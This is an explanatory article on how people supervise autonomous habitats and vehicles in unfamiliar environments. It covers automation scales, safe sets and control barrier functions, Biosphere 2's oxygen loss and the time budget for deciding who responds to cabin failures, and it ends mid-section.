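# Human oversight of autonomous AI systems that run habitats and vehicles in unfamiliar environments

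## What supervising an autonomous habitat or vehicle involves

In an autonomous habitat or vehicle, software does work that a crew, a driver or a control room would otherwise do. A space station whose computers balance the power supply is partly autonomous, and a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat is more so. Human oversight is how people keep authority over such a machine. An overseer is anyone with both the authority and the means to approve, stop or change what the machine does, whether they are on board, across town or on another planet.

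Oversight is fairly easy to arrange where engineers know the surroundings well. An office lift runs into few unusual situations, and its designers could list most of them. Nobody can write such a list for a lunar base or for a robotaxi in a city it has just entered, so the people in charge have to supervise the system through situations that neither they nor its designers foresaw.

### What the software does

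A habitat needs breathable air, power, cooling and maintenance. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from NASA's Ames Research Center (Frank, 2019), divides the work of running a crewed spacecraft into monitoring (determining its state), planning (deciding what it should do and when), execution (choosing the next step and checking whether the last one worked) and fault management (detecting problems and working out their consequences). People on the ground do most of this work for the International Space Station (ISS). One team plans how to point the solar arrays, another plans the crew's day, and the two plans have to be compatible before either can be carried out.

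Software does more of the work when the crew is small or away. NASA's 2019 plans for Gateway, a station that would orbit the Moon, assumed four astronauts for a few months of each year and required the empty station to operate for up to 21 days without contact with Earth. Software alone cannot make physical repairs, such as patching a hull. Burrows (2024), in *Robots to help with human habitation in space*, describes a Harvard team that is developing robots to replace damaged parts, motivated by the possibility of a meteorite strike between crewed missions.

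A vehicle's software has to choose a route and a speed and deal with hazards on the way. To do that, it must perceive its surroundings, work out where it is, and plan and control its motion. The amount of this work that people do themselves varies a good deal. A robotaxi passenger supplies little more than a destination, while human planners have for decades sketched the routes of Mars rovers as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

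A car can often stop when something goes wrong, but a habitat with people in it has to keep making air.

### Scripts, planners and language-model agents

The word "autonomous" covers software of very different kinds, and an overseer has to check each kind differently.

A script runs steps that people wrote beforehand. In one ISS demonstration that Frank describes, a single operator action started a script that powered up and configured an experiment rack. The script issued 59 commands, monitored 236 data items, and covered specific duties of three flight controllers. An overseer can read the whole script before it runs, but the script cannot handle a situation that none of its branches fits.

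A planner receives goals, limits and a model of the equipment, and computes the steps itself. NASA tested one on a simulated empty habitat passing through a 55-minute eclipse, when solar power stops. The planner had to schedule 13 electrical loads without exceeding the power available at any moment or the energy available over two hours. It also had to follow rules such as a 30-minute limit on how long a given system could stay off. It recalculated every five minutes and whenever a fault occurred. The full system monitored 208 parameters, could respond to 159 faults that engineers had anticipated, and managed plans of 312 steps. Because no person wrote those steps, an overseer has to examine the limits and the equipment model as well as the finished plan before trusting it.

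A language-model agent is newer. A language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that generates text in response to input. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that its output can request a sensor reading or send a robot to look at something. Such an agent can use an astronaut's spoken remark about an odd smell, which the eclipse planner could not. But nobody can list the agent's possible outputs in advance.

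Researchers disagree about how directly an AI agent should control a habitat or vehicle. *ASTREA* (2025) presents an agent for spacecraft thermal control that was tested on flight hardware. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) lists several projects in which a model, or a network it trains, controls the spacecraft, but its own agent designs and tests controllers offline and never commands the vehicle. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) takes a middle position. In its habitat prototype, the agent gathers and explains evidence, while conventional software carries out consequential commands after the crew approves them.

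### Forms of oversight and levels of automation

People can exercise authority before the machine acts, while it acts, or after.

Approval beforehand means that a person examines a proposed action or plan and allows it to go ahead. Mars rover teams work this way, sending up a plan that the rover then carries out alone. The approver can judge the proposal only on what they know at the time. People can also pre-authorise a class of action for the machine to take alone under stated conditions, such as shutting off ventilation when a toxic-gas alarm sounds.

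*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, treats real-time monitoring and the ability to override a system as the core of meaningful oversight, but questions how often either is achievable with software that works faster than people can follow. It adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when an action is irreversible. In a habitat, for example, a stop command sent after an airlock has vented would not bring back the lost air.

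Review afterwards means that people study a record of what the machine did. In the prototype by Lopez-Francos and colleagues, the software keeps a log that it can add to but not delete from, and a ground team can go through the log when communications allow. Review can't prevent the first harm, but it can stop a recurring fault from causing a second if the record is complete enough to show the fault.

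The best-known general scale for dividing work between people and computers has ten levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed it in 1978 while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles. At the lowest level a person does the whole job, and at the highest the computer does it and decides whether to tell anyone. The middle levels closely match the forms of oversight. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, at level 6 it announces the action early enough for a person to stop it, and at level 7 it acts and then reports.

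Road vehicles have their own scale, J3016, from the standards body SAE International. It runs from 0 (no automation of driving) to 5 (the system drives anywhere a person could). The important boundaries lie in between:

| J3016 level | Who watches the road | Who deals with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human driver, constantly | The human driver |
| 3 | The system, within set conditions | The human driver, when the system asks |
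| 4 | The system, within set conditions | The system, which must bring the car to a stable state such as a stop off the road |

Today's driverless taxis are at level 4. A scale like this suits a car better than a habitat, because a habitat has no single level of automation. A station may cut ventilation automatically within seconds of an alarm but still need a person's approval to restart a computer.

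### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

"Unfamiliar and imperfect surroundings" can mean at least four things, and a good response to one may be useless against another.

Conditions may fall outside the operating envelope, the stated range in which designers intend the system to work. In June 2018, a dust storm spread around Mars and blocked the sunlight that powered NASA's rover Opportunity. The rover lost contact and never regained it. A system can fail this way even if its software has no faults.

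The model of the environment may be wrong even when conditions look ordinary. In 2009, the Mars rover Spirit, Opportunity's twin, drove onto a crust that hid loose sand. Its wheels broke through, and it never got out. Such an error is harder to catch than a storm because the measurements can look normal until something goes wrong.

Degraded sensors or hardware may give the machine false readings when nothing is wrong in its surroundings. On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the ISS indicated that toxic ammonia was leaking into the cabin. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew shut themselves in the Russian part of the station. According to Lopez-Francos and colleagues, controllers noticed that the other signs of a real leak were missing and traced the alarm to a faulty indication from a unit that relays data between sensors and computers. Switching the unit off and on cleared the alarm,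 and air measurements found no ammonia.

Subsystems may also interact in ways nobody foresaw. Suppose a habitat's power manager saves electricity during an eclipse by switching off a fan that also moves cabin air past the carbon dioxide sensor. The sensor then samples a pocket of still, clean air while carbon dioxide builds up where the crew sleeps. Each part has worked as specified, so testing the fan, the sensor and the power manager separately would not have revealed the problem.

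An overseer rarely knows at first which kind of problem has occurred. The 2015 alarm looked exactly like a real leak, and the crew were right to treat it as one until the evidence changed.

### What the overseer lacks

The most obvious shortage is time. How much a supervisor has depends on the time to effect, which is the interval between the first sign of a problem and serious harm if nobody acts. A message to Mars can take up to 22 minutes each way, so a question and its answer can take 44 minutes, plus the time someone spends thinking. The people or systems already there have to handle any problem with a shorter time to effect. Messages to a road vehicle travel a much shorter distance, but there is still little time to act. A taxi at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in the two seconds a remote person might need to make sense of a video picture.

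Urgent problems are also not very rare. *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025), a presentation by a NASA scientist, gives an average of 1.7 incidents a year in ISS vehicle systems that required urgent diagnosis, and about 29 alarms a year of the class that calls for immediate action. At those rates, a three-year Mars mission would have roughly five such incidents and close to 90 alarms. A Mars ship will differ from the ISS, so this is only a rough guide, but it would be risky to assume there will be none.

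Information is also in short supply. A distant overseer sees telemetry, the measurements that the machine sends back, and the same telemetry often fits several causes. People on board can look, listen and smell, but they don't have a team of specialists. Vera counts about 70 flight controllers supporting the ISS over three daily shifts, in 22 disciplines, with some 660 years of console experience between them. A handful of astronauts cannot match that expertise. Written procedures are of limited help because they are, in Vera's phrase, "one failure deep", meaning that they cover how to handle one fault but give much less guidance on a second fault on top of the first.

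Supervision also takes attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects decades of research on automation to present-day AI agents, and argues that overseeing them erodes the abilities that oversight depends on, while nearly all the burden falls on the user. Robotaxi figures give an idea of how thinly attention can be spread. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports regulator data for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars in California made 161,824 stops at which a remote team helped. That is about one stop every 200 miles, so watching a single car would be very dull, but across the state it averages one call about every 49 seconds.

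Communication delay makes the attention problem worse. NASA ran simulated habitat missions with delays typical of the Moon (1.2 to 5 seconds), a near-Earth asteroid (50 seconds) and Mars (300 seconds). Frank reports that mental workload generally rose with the delay for both astronauts and flight controllers, and that planning and fault-management software reduced it. Automation can therefore ease an overseer's workload as well as dull their attention, and the effect depends largely on which tasks it takes over.

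### How far autonomy has come by late 2026

Autonomy is much further along in road vehicles than in habitats. Waymo's driverless service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Hubbard puts its California rides that month at 1.53 million. On Mars, Perseverance completed two drives in December 2025 on routes planned by an AI model and checked by engineers. Agentic AI for crewed habitats is at an earlier stage. Lopez-Francos and colleagues' system is a laboratory prototype that has run one scenario from start to finish, using a simulated gas reading, and has not yet been shown to improve anyone's diagnosis. A medical robot that NASA and Google are testing for deep-space crews is also a proof of concept (Dille, 2026, *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions*).

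No AI is publicly known to run a crewed habitat unaided. Sergei Krikalev, who oversees crewed programmes at the Russian space agency Roscosmos, called the use of AI on the ISS a scientific experiment that helps cosmonauts prepare their daily reports, according to Воробьева (2026), in *В Роскосмосе рассказали об использовании ИИ на МКС*. Two days after landing in July 2026, the cosmonaut Sergei Kud-Sverchkov said that the system was still in testing and not yet a real assistant. *俄宇航员：国际空间站上的人工智能系统尚未真正成为乘组的助手* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports his explanation that developers still have to adapt it to the station's noise, its jargon and the crew's mixture of Russian and English. These accounts do not cover China's Tiangong station. The first commercial stations may differ, but as of February 2026 the earliest was expected to launch in 2027, according to NASASpaceFlight's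 *Vast and Axiom awarded new private missions to ISS* (2026).

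## Separating what can be controlled from what cannot

A control room can order a taxi to slow down on an icy road but cannot remove the ice. Oversight works only through things that people or the machine can change. Its designers therefore start by listing the factors that affect safety and working out how much anyone can do about each.

### Sorting the factors

Sorting factors into four groups is enough for most purposes. Some factors can be controlled directly with an actuator, such as a brake, pump or heater. Others cannot be controlled, but a buffer can absorb their effects for a while. A buffer is a reserve of something, such as air, power, distance or time, that delays harm after a failure. A third group can only be observed. The rest are unknown, because nobody has thought of them or nobody can measure them.

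| Group | Robotaxi | Sealed habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Directly controllable | Speed, steering, route | Cabin temperature, fan speed |
| Controllable through a buffer or margin | Sudden braking by the car ahead (following distance) | Loss of sunlight in an eclipse (batteries) |
| Observable but not controllable | Rain, fog, traffic | Dust storms, solar activity |
| Unknown | Ice hidden under fresh snow | A slow chemical reaction in the walls |

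It is easier to check that an actuator exists than that it acts far enough and fast enough. Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993, had a machine that removed carbon dioxide from the air. Taber MacCallum, the crew member who designed it, wrote in *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions* (1993) that it could remove 100 to 200 parts per million a day, while one dark day could add 300 to 400. Putting carbon dioxide in the "directly controllable" row would therefore have been misleading, because the crew could manage it only over a season, by storing it as limestone in winter. *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System* (Nelson, Dempster and colleagues, 1994) reports that they also lowered night temperatures and stopped composting to reduce the carbon dioxide given off by plants and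 soil.

The list should include how long each buffer lasts. A battery that can run a habitat for 70 minutes covers a 55-minute eclipse and leaves 15 minutes to spare if the solar arrays fail to restart. This duration largely sets the time to effect, which limits who could respond in time. The list should also include how late and how reliable the measurement is for each factor that people can only observe. A camera can detect rain from far off, but a car may be able to measure its grip only when it brakes.

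People can list the quantities to monitor without knowing every factor that might disturb them. *Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)* (Allen and Nelson, 1999) gives the concerns that the project's planners chose to watch closely, including oxygen going too high or too low. The planners did not foresee the process that would lower the oxygen, but the building had instruments to measure it.

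The division between what can and cannot be controlled also goes out of date. Brakes wear and batteries lose capacity, so a factor that was controllable last year may no longer be. *Characterizing Self-Sufficiency and Habitability for Autonomous Deep-Space Habitat Operations* (Zaccarine, 2024) describes how information should flow through a deep-space habitat and includes a step for updating the boundaries of what counts as normal.

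### From the sorting to the operating envelope

The operating envelope is based on this sorting. It sets ranges for factors that people can only observe, such as the strongest wind in which a drone may fly. It also sets minimum levels for buffers, and limits that the machine has to keep for controllable factors. Biosphere 2's planners specified temperatures of roughly 35 to 110°F (2 to 43°C), and the operators kept carbon dioxide below 5,000 ppm to protect the chemistry of the building's small ocean.

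Specifying only the largest disturbance is often not enough. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) notes that designers typically also specify how quickly the disturbance can change from place to place. A drone that can handle a steady 8 m/s wind may still hit a wall if it flies out from behind a building and the wind rises to that speed within one metre.

The limits also depend on each other. A car's safe speed depends on the grip of the road, so "friction of at least 0.2" means little in an envelope until somebody adds a speed and a distance. The distance a car needs to stop is

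stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). The first term is how far the car travels before the brakes act, and the second is how far it travels while braking. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and with 0.7 for a good surface and 0.2 for a slippery one, the results are:

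| Speed | Friction | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 0.7 | 10 m | 29 m | 39 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 0.2 | 10 m | 102 m | 112 m |
| 11.4 m/s (41 km/h) | 0.2 | 6 m | 33 m | 39 m |

Suppose the car's sensors can reliably spot an obstacle 39 metres ahead. On the good surface, 20 m/s is just acceptable. Nobody can control the grip on the slippery surface, so the software has to slow the car to about 11 m/s there. Each kilometre then takes 88 seconds instead of 50.

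### The safe set

Control theory generalises this reasoning to any machine. The state x is the set of numbers that describe the system at one moment, here the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The control u is what the machine can set, here how hard it brakes. The disturbance d is an influence that nobody controls, here the grip. The state changes according to a rule, dx/dt = f(x, u, d). Engineers then choose limits that x must stay within (the distance must not reach zero) and a range D of disturbances to assume (a friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.7).

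The safe set contains every state from which some choice of u can keep x within its limits for every d in D. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres from an obstacle, is in the safe set if friction is certain to be 0.7, because it needs only 39 metres to stop. If friction might be 0.2, the car is outside the set, because no command can guarantee that it will stop in time, even though every instrument may read normally. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) draws the same distinction, for cars in emergency manoeuvres, between being safe at this instant and being able to stay safe. An overseer should care more about the edge of the safe set than about the crash, because the edge is the last point at which an order is sure to prevent a crash.

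For a car and one obstacle, the stopping formula gives the safe set directly. For most machines, the safe set has to be computed, and the standard method is reachability analysis. Working backwards from the failure states, the computer finds the states from which the worst disturbance could force a failure within one small time step, whatever the controls did. It adds these to the failure states and repeats the process until it finds no more. The remaining states form the safe set.

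Tonkens and colleagues describe the method as a game. One player chooses the controls to maximize the smallest safety margin along the path, while an opponent chooses the disturbances to shrink it. This gives every state a value. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the machine can avoid failure from states where the value is zero or more, but not from states where it is negative. This holds only for the dynamics, actuator limits and disturbances that the engineers specified.

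The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, the two-variable car needs 10,000 cells, but a drone described by ten variables needs 100 billion billion. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the value. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, warn that these networks can err in either direction, so that in rare arrangements of obstacles they mark unsafe states as safe with no sign of the error. They designed their own model so that the remaining error is on the cautious side, and report markedly fewer collisions than the methods they compared it with on a simulated ten-variable quadrotor.

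A control barrier function does a related job while the machine is running. It is a formula h(x) that is positive inside a chosen safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must keep

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as less of it remains. For the car, ignoring reaction time, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance at friction 0.2. At 10 m/s the braking distance is about 25 metres. With α at 0.5 per second, the rule asks nothing of a car 50 metres from the obstacle. At 35 metres it requires about half of the available braking, and at 25 metres all of it.

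A safety filter is a program that enforces such a rule by changing the main controller's commands as little as possible. The main controller can then be something nobody fully understands, such as a neural network, which is why runtime assurance relies on boundaries of this kind. But the filter needs a valid h, and Tonkens and colleagues note that finding one for a complicated system is still an unsolved problem in general.

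### When the assumed range is wrong

The guarantee covers only the disturbances in D. Suppose the engineers believed friction would never fall below 0.4. They would calculate that a car could travel at about 15.7 m/s and still stop within 39 metres. On a road where friction is 0.2, a car driving at that speed and braking perfectly would reach the obstacle at about 11 m/s, or 40 km/h. The proof would contain no mathematical error, and the software would have done exactly what the engineers specified.

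Making D very wide does not work either. If the engineers allowed for friction of 0.02, the same car could travel at only about 3.8 m/s, little more than a jogging pace. In a harder problem, the safe set can be empty, which means the machine is not allowed to operate in any state.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses d for wind gusts, hostile vehicles, and friction that the engineers left out of their model. The range D therefore has to include the engineers' mistakes about the machine, which are hard to bound because the engineers don't know what they got wrong.

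### Learning the range during operation

Where nobody knows D in advance, the machine can try to estimate it from its own measurements, but the resulting guarantee is weaker. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026), a paper on robot arms, gives an absolute guarantee if engineers know a correct bound on how fast the disturbance can vary. If they estimate the bound from data, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and only if recent errors are representative of the next ones.

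The usual tool for the estimate is conformal prediction, which turns a record of past errors into a bound on the next error. Suppose the software predicts how much the wind will accelerate the vehicle 100 times and is wrong by less than 0.3 m/s² 95 times. It then uses roughly 0.3 m/s² as a 95% bound. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) used this method on a 38-gram quadrotor flying a figure of eight past two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. A neural network learned the effect of the wind during the flight, updating twice a second. The software recalculated the error bound ten times a second, giving recent errors more weight, and a safety filter used the latest bound to correct the drone's commands 100 times a second. The filter kept the drone well away from the obstacles when the bound was wide and let it fly closer as the predictions improved.

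An overseer told that a system is "95% safe" should ask what the percentage applies to. A basic 95% conformal bound applies to a single prediction. If 100 predictions were independent, the chance that all of them stayed within their bounds would be about 0.6%. A single miss rarely causes a crash, because the error would also have to push the machine towards danger at a bad moment, so neither figure gives the chance of a safe flight.

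Tonkens and colleagues take a different approach for a drone in patchy wind, training a family of value functions beforehand, each for a wind that grows at a different rate. In flight, the software measures the present wind and how fast it is changing, and assumes the worst rate of change will continue. Variation over space can be treated as variation over time. If wind varies by at most 0.1 m/s per metre and the drone flies at no more than 5 m/s, the wind at the drone can change by at most 0.5 m/s each second. Tonkens and colleagues report substantially better safety than existing methods in simulation and on a real quadcopter. The method still requires a known maximum wind, a known maximum rate of change, and a place where the drone can stay safe whatever happens, such as open sky above a city.

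Other work reduces how much engineers must assume. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates the range of disturbances from data inside a learned simulation, whereas earlier methods relied on people to prescribe it. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) extends a method that builds a safe set directly from recorded motion. The original version needs a limit on how sharply the machine's behaviour can change between states, and it becomes more cautious the further a state lies from the recorded data. The new version assumes that engineers know the form of the equations but not some of the numbers in them, so measurements in one place also give information about distant states. This is very useful if the form is right, but if a rover team leaves sinking out of its equations, the method will produce confident estimates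 for the wrong model.

Learning can also come too late. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) updates its disturbance bound as the system runs, and explicitly assumes that a safe command will still exist after every update. That assumption fails if the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 39 metres from an obstacle, when the software correctly estimates that friction is 0.2, because the car can no longer stop in time. In unfamiliar surroundings a machine should therefore start with a wide D and narrow it as evidence accumulates, even though it will make slow progress at first.

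### Requisite variety

A controller also needs enough different responses. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety, where variety is the number of distinct possibilities. In the law's simplest form, if a system faces 12 disturbances that each need a different response, and the controller has only four responses, at least three outcomes will remain (12 divided by 4). If only one outcome is acceptable, some disturbances will lead to an unacceptable one, whichever responses the controller uses.

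The law applies to overseers as well. Someone with only a stop button can either press it or not, and stopping the air supply in a crewed habitat doesn't help. Designers can give overseers more responses, or they can use buffers to reduce the number of disturbances that need one. With a large battery, for example, overseers can respond to a 10-minute power cut and a 40-minute one in the same way, by waiting.

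Ashby's law gives the minimum number of different responses a controller needs, but having that many does not guarantee success. The responses may be too weak, or the controller may be unable to tell which disturbance it is facing. Biosphere 2 had trouble with both.

### The missing oxygen in Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2 was meant to be a small version of the Earth, with a rainforest, a savannah, a desert, an ocean and a farm sharing about 200,000 cubic metres of air. The crew entered on 26 September 1991. *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* (Dempster, 2008) reports that oxygen then fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.4% over some 475 days, an average of about 140 ppm a day. Within a year it had reached 16%, which gave the crew as little oxygen as they would get at an altitude of about 3,300 metres.

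After 16 months the crew still did not know what had caused the oxygen deficit. In late January 1993 MacCallum called it one of the biggest mysteries so far. The carbon dioxide machine accounted for only about a fifth of the deficit. He suspected the soil, because nothing else in the building was large enough to hold 12,000 kilograms of oxygen, but there were two competing theories about the chemistry.

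Severinghaus and colleagues (1994), in *Oxygen Loss in Biosphere 2*, found that microbes in the rich soil consumed oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide faster than the plants could reverse the exchange. They also found that bare concrete inside the building absorbed much of this carbon dioxide and turned it into calcium carbonate, trapping the oxygen. Hawkins (2023), who developed a computer simulation of the building, explains that the uptake was unexpectedly large because concrete absorbs far more carbon dioxide when the air contains a lot of it.

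Either process would have been easier to recognise alone. Without the concrete, the soil would have released roughly one molecule of carbon dioxide into the air for each molecule of oxygen lost. A 6.5 percentage point loss of oxygen would therefore have added about 65,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, less any extra the plants took up. The actual average in January 1993 was 3,500 ppm. MacCallum put the start of human health problems at about 9,000 to 11,000 ppm, so the concrete may well have protected the crew from carbon dioxide while it hid what was happening to their oxygen.

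The daily readings didn't help much either, because carbon dioxide rose and fell by 500 to 600 ppm between day and night, several times the average daily loss of oxygen. The planners had first built a 480-cubic-metre prototype, but intended people to live in it for no more than about a month. Even if the prototype had lost oxygen at the same rate as the full building, its oxygen level would have fallen by only 0.4 percentage points in that time.

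A leakier building would have concealed the problem. Dempster models the oxygen concentration C with

dC/dt = (Cₐ − C)r + f(t)

where Cₐ is the concentration outside, r the share of the air that leaks and is replaced each day, and f(t) the change caused by processes inside. If those processes remove 140 ppm a day and 1% of the air leaks daily, the two effects balance when oxygen is 14,000 ppm below normal, at about 19.5%. The fall would have stopped there, and Dempster concludes that a leak of this size would have hidden the decline. Biosphere 2 leaked less than 10% a year, so its oxygen kept falling until people had to explain it. A test habitat on Earth can appear stable because the surrounding atmosphere is quietly topping it up, which it could not do on the Moon.

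Managers began adding oxygen from outside in mid-January 1993, before the loss had been explained. Allen and Nelson report that this raised the oxygen level from a low of 14.2% to about 19.5%, and that it then drifted down to 18.3% by the end of the mission in September. The crew had no effective remedy of their own. MacCallum considered equipment that extracts oxygen from carbon dioxide, but the air held too little of the gas. In summer, carbon dioxide averaged 0.12% of the air while oxygen was falling by 0.26 percentage points a month, so converting all the carbon dioxide would have replaced about two weeks' loss.

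Oxygen therefore moved between groups. At closure, the planners expected plants and soil to regulate it. The crew could then observe it but not control it, until a supply from outside let people control it directly. Nobody knew the cause during the worst of the decline. The large volume of air in the building saved the situation, because the decline took 16 months to become dangerous. The Earth's margin is far larger. According to Broecker's *Et tu, O2?*, burning all the world's fossil fuels and trees would not put its oxygen reserve at risk.

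### More control or a narrower task

Designers can respond to such surprises in two ways, both compatible with Ashby's law. They can widen control by adding sensors and actuators, or narrow the task by simplifying systems, enlarging buffers and restricting the conditions in which the machine is allowed to work.

The case for more control is strongest where safety margins add a lot of time or weight. Suppose a taxi's route is slippery on one day in twenty. A taxi that cannot measure grip has to drive at 11.4 m/s every day, and needs nearly 15 minutes for 10 kilometres. With a reliable grip sensor, it could slow down only when necessary, and the average would fall below 9 minutes. In a habitat, the margin is heavy because it includes stored oxygen. Covering Biosphere 2's oxygen loss from tanks would have taken 12 tonnes. Its builders could have sealed the concrete instead if they had known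 that it mattered, and better measurements might have helped them find out.

However, each added sensor and actuator can also fail or interact with the rest of the system. A faulty data unit caused the false ammonia alarm on the ISS in 2015. If the taxi's grip sensor reports a good surface on a slippery day, the car will drive at 20 m/s and hit an obstacle 39 metres away at about 17 m/s. The sensor that saved six minutes therefore also adds a crash risk. More equipment also needs more maintenance and spare parts.

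Nelson and colleagues argue for buffers in habitats. Carbon dioxide stayed in Biosphere 2's air for about four days on average, against about three years in the Earth's atmosphere, because the building had so little air relative to its soil and plants. They cite modellers who warned that a life-support system without large enough buffers would face "coordination problems more acute than in any ecosystem found on earth". The designers chose soil over hydroponics, in which crops grow in a nutrient solution, partly because soil would buffer and stabilise the system. It did so in one respect, as trace gases stayed at safe levels and the crew never needed to clean the air by forcing it through the farm's soil.

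The same soil consumed the oxygen. A buffer that is alive or chemically active can cause disturbances of its own and hide others, as the concrete did. A tank of oxygen is safer because people can read its level and it reacts with nothing. The Russian facility Bios-3, with a volume of 315 cubic metres, had a narrower task than Biosphere 2. It regenerated over 90% of its air and water during closures of four and six months, but produced only about half of its crew's food. A crew with no resupply might not be able to accept that loss of capability.

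Where a mistake would do harm within seconds, or where nobody yet knows what the sensors are missing, there is a stronger case for a narrow task and a large, simple buffer. More sensing is still worth having from the start, because the record it produces can later justify wider operating limits.

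## Deciding who decides: crew, machine or distant operator

The size of a buffer also limits who can take charge when something fails. Mission control may understand a leak better than anyone on board, but its engineers cannot help if the air runs out before their instructions arrive.

### The time-budget rule

Whoever is responsible for a failure, whether a person or a program, has to finish responding before serious harm occurs. That requires

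detection + communication + decision + action < time to effect

Detection lasts from the first sign of trouble until an instrument or a person picks it up. Communication is the round-trip delay plus any wait for a link, and is zero for people and software on board. Decision includes working out what is wrong. Action lasts until the remedy takes effect, so a valve that takes three minutes to close adds three minutes. If these four times add up to too long a delay, authority has to move to someone nearer, or to the machine if nobody is near enough.

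The rule needs pessimistic figures, because a controller who usually decides in 5 minutes but occasionally takes 30 will sometimes be too late for a failure that allows only 20 minutes to respond.

*Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) examines a ship that waits empty in Mars orbit while its crew works on the surface. Mars would block the ship's link to Earth for about an hour in every two-hour orbit, and the Sun would block it for two to three weeks when it lay between the planets. During those weeks, only the crew on the surface could help, and only when the ship passed within range. The study therefore requires every subsystem to have a time to criticality (NASA's near-equivalent of time to effect) of at least several hours.

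Some equipment is far from meeting that. For sudden faults in onboard electronics, the study gives a time to effect of seconds at present and a target of months. Engineers can close such a gap by lengthening the time to effect instead of transferring authority. One method is safing, in which the ship shuts down part of a faulty subsystem to protect critical subsystems. Tougher materials and simpler connections between subsystems also help.

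The study also covers how often each subsystem needs a planned command, an unplanned intervention, or someone to look at its telemetry. These intervals matter because a ship that can handle every emergency alone may still fail during three weeks without contact if it needs a routine command every few days.

### Two failures in the same cabin

Take a cabin of 100 cubic metres, roughly the volume of a small flat, with four people inside and air at sea-level pressure.

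Suppose the machine that removes carbon dioxide stops. Each person breathes out about 1 kg of the gas a day, so the four of them add 0.167 kg, or 3.8 moles, every hour. The ideal gas law gives the hourly rise in its pressure:

Δp = nRT/V = (3.8 × 8.31 × 295)/100 ≈ 93 Pa, or 0.7 mmHg

where n is the number of moles added, R the gas constant, T the temperature in kelvin and V the volume. NASA-STD-3001, the agency's health standard for crewed spacecraft, limits the one-hour average to 3 mmHg. Starting from clean, well-mixed air, the cabin would pass that limit after between four and five hours. It would take 10 to 12 hours to reach the level at which MacCallum expected health problems to begin in Biosphere 2.

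Now suppose the remover is working, but something punches a hole of 1 square centimetre in the wall. Air escaping into a vacuum cannot exceed the speed of sound at the narrowest point of the hole, a condition known as choked flow. As a result, the cabin loses the same volume of air every second whatever its pressure, about 20 litres for a hole this size. If the temperature stays constant, the pressure falls exponentially:

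p(t) = p₀e^(−t/τ), where τ = V/(A × 199 m/s) ≈ 5,000 seconds, or 84 minutes

Here p₀ is the starting pressure and A is the area of the hole. The fall from 101 kPa to 70 kPa takes 84 × ln(101/70), or about 31 minutes. At 70 kPa the air is as thin as at an altitude of 3,000 metres, and after an hour it would be as thin as at 5,500 metres. A ragged hole lets less air through, and at 80% of the ideal flow the crew would have 38 minutes before the pressure reached 70 kPa.

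After a 40-minute exchange between Earth and Mars, the pressure would be about 63 kPa, even if people on Earth decided instantly. The table compares possible responders, using limits of 3 mmHg and 70 kPa and assumed times for detection, decision and action.

| Failure and responder | Detection | Communication | Decision | Action | Total | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, mission control | 30 min | 40 min | 60 min | 30 min | 160 min | about 260 min |
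| Hole, mission control | 1 min | 40 min | 15 min | 5 min | 61 min | 31 min |
| Hole, crew awake on board | 1 min | 0 | 5 min | 5 min | 11 min | 31 min |
| Hole, onboard software | 1 min | 0 | under 1 min | 2 min | under 4 min | 31 min |

Mission control on Earth could therefore manage the carbon dioxide failure but not the hole, although this depends on the state of the cabin. If carbon dioxide is already at 2 mmHg when the remover stops, it will reach 3 mmHg in less than an hour and a half, too soon for mission control, which needs 160 minutes. The size of the hole matters even more. The pressure would fall to 70 kPa in about two days with a hole of 1 square millimetre, and in three minutes with one of 10 square centimetres.

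The operating plan can therefore state who takes charge of a leak according to how much time remains, since a rule such as "mission control handles leaks" is too crude. Software on board can measure how fast the pressure is falling and calculate the time left. In this cabin, a drop of 1.2 kPa in the first minute means that about half an hour is left.

### What ground control loses with distance

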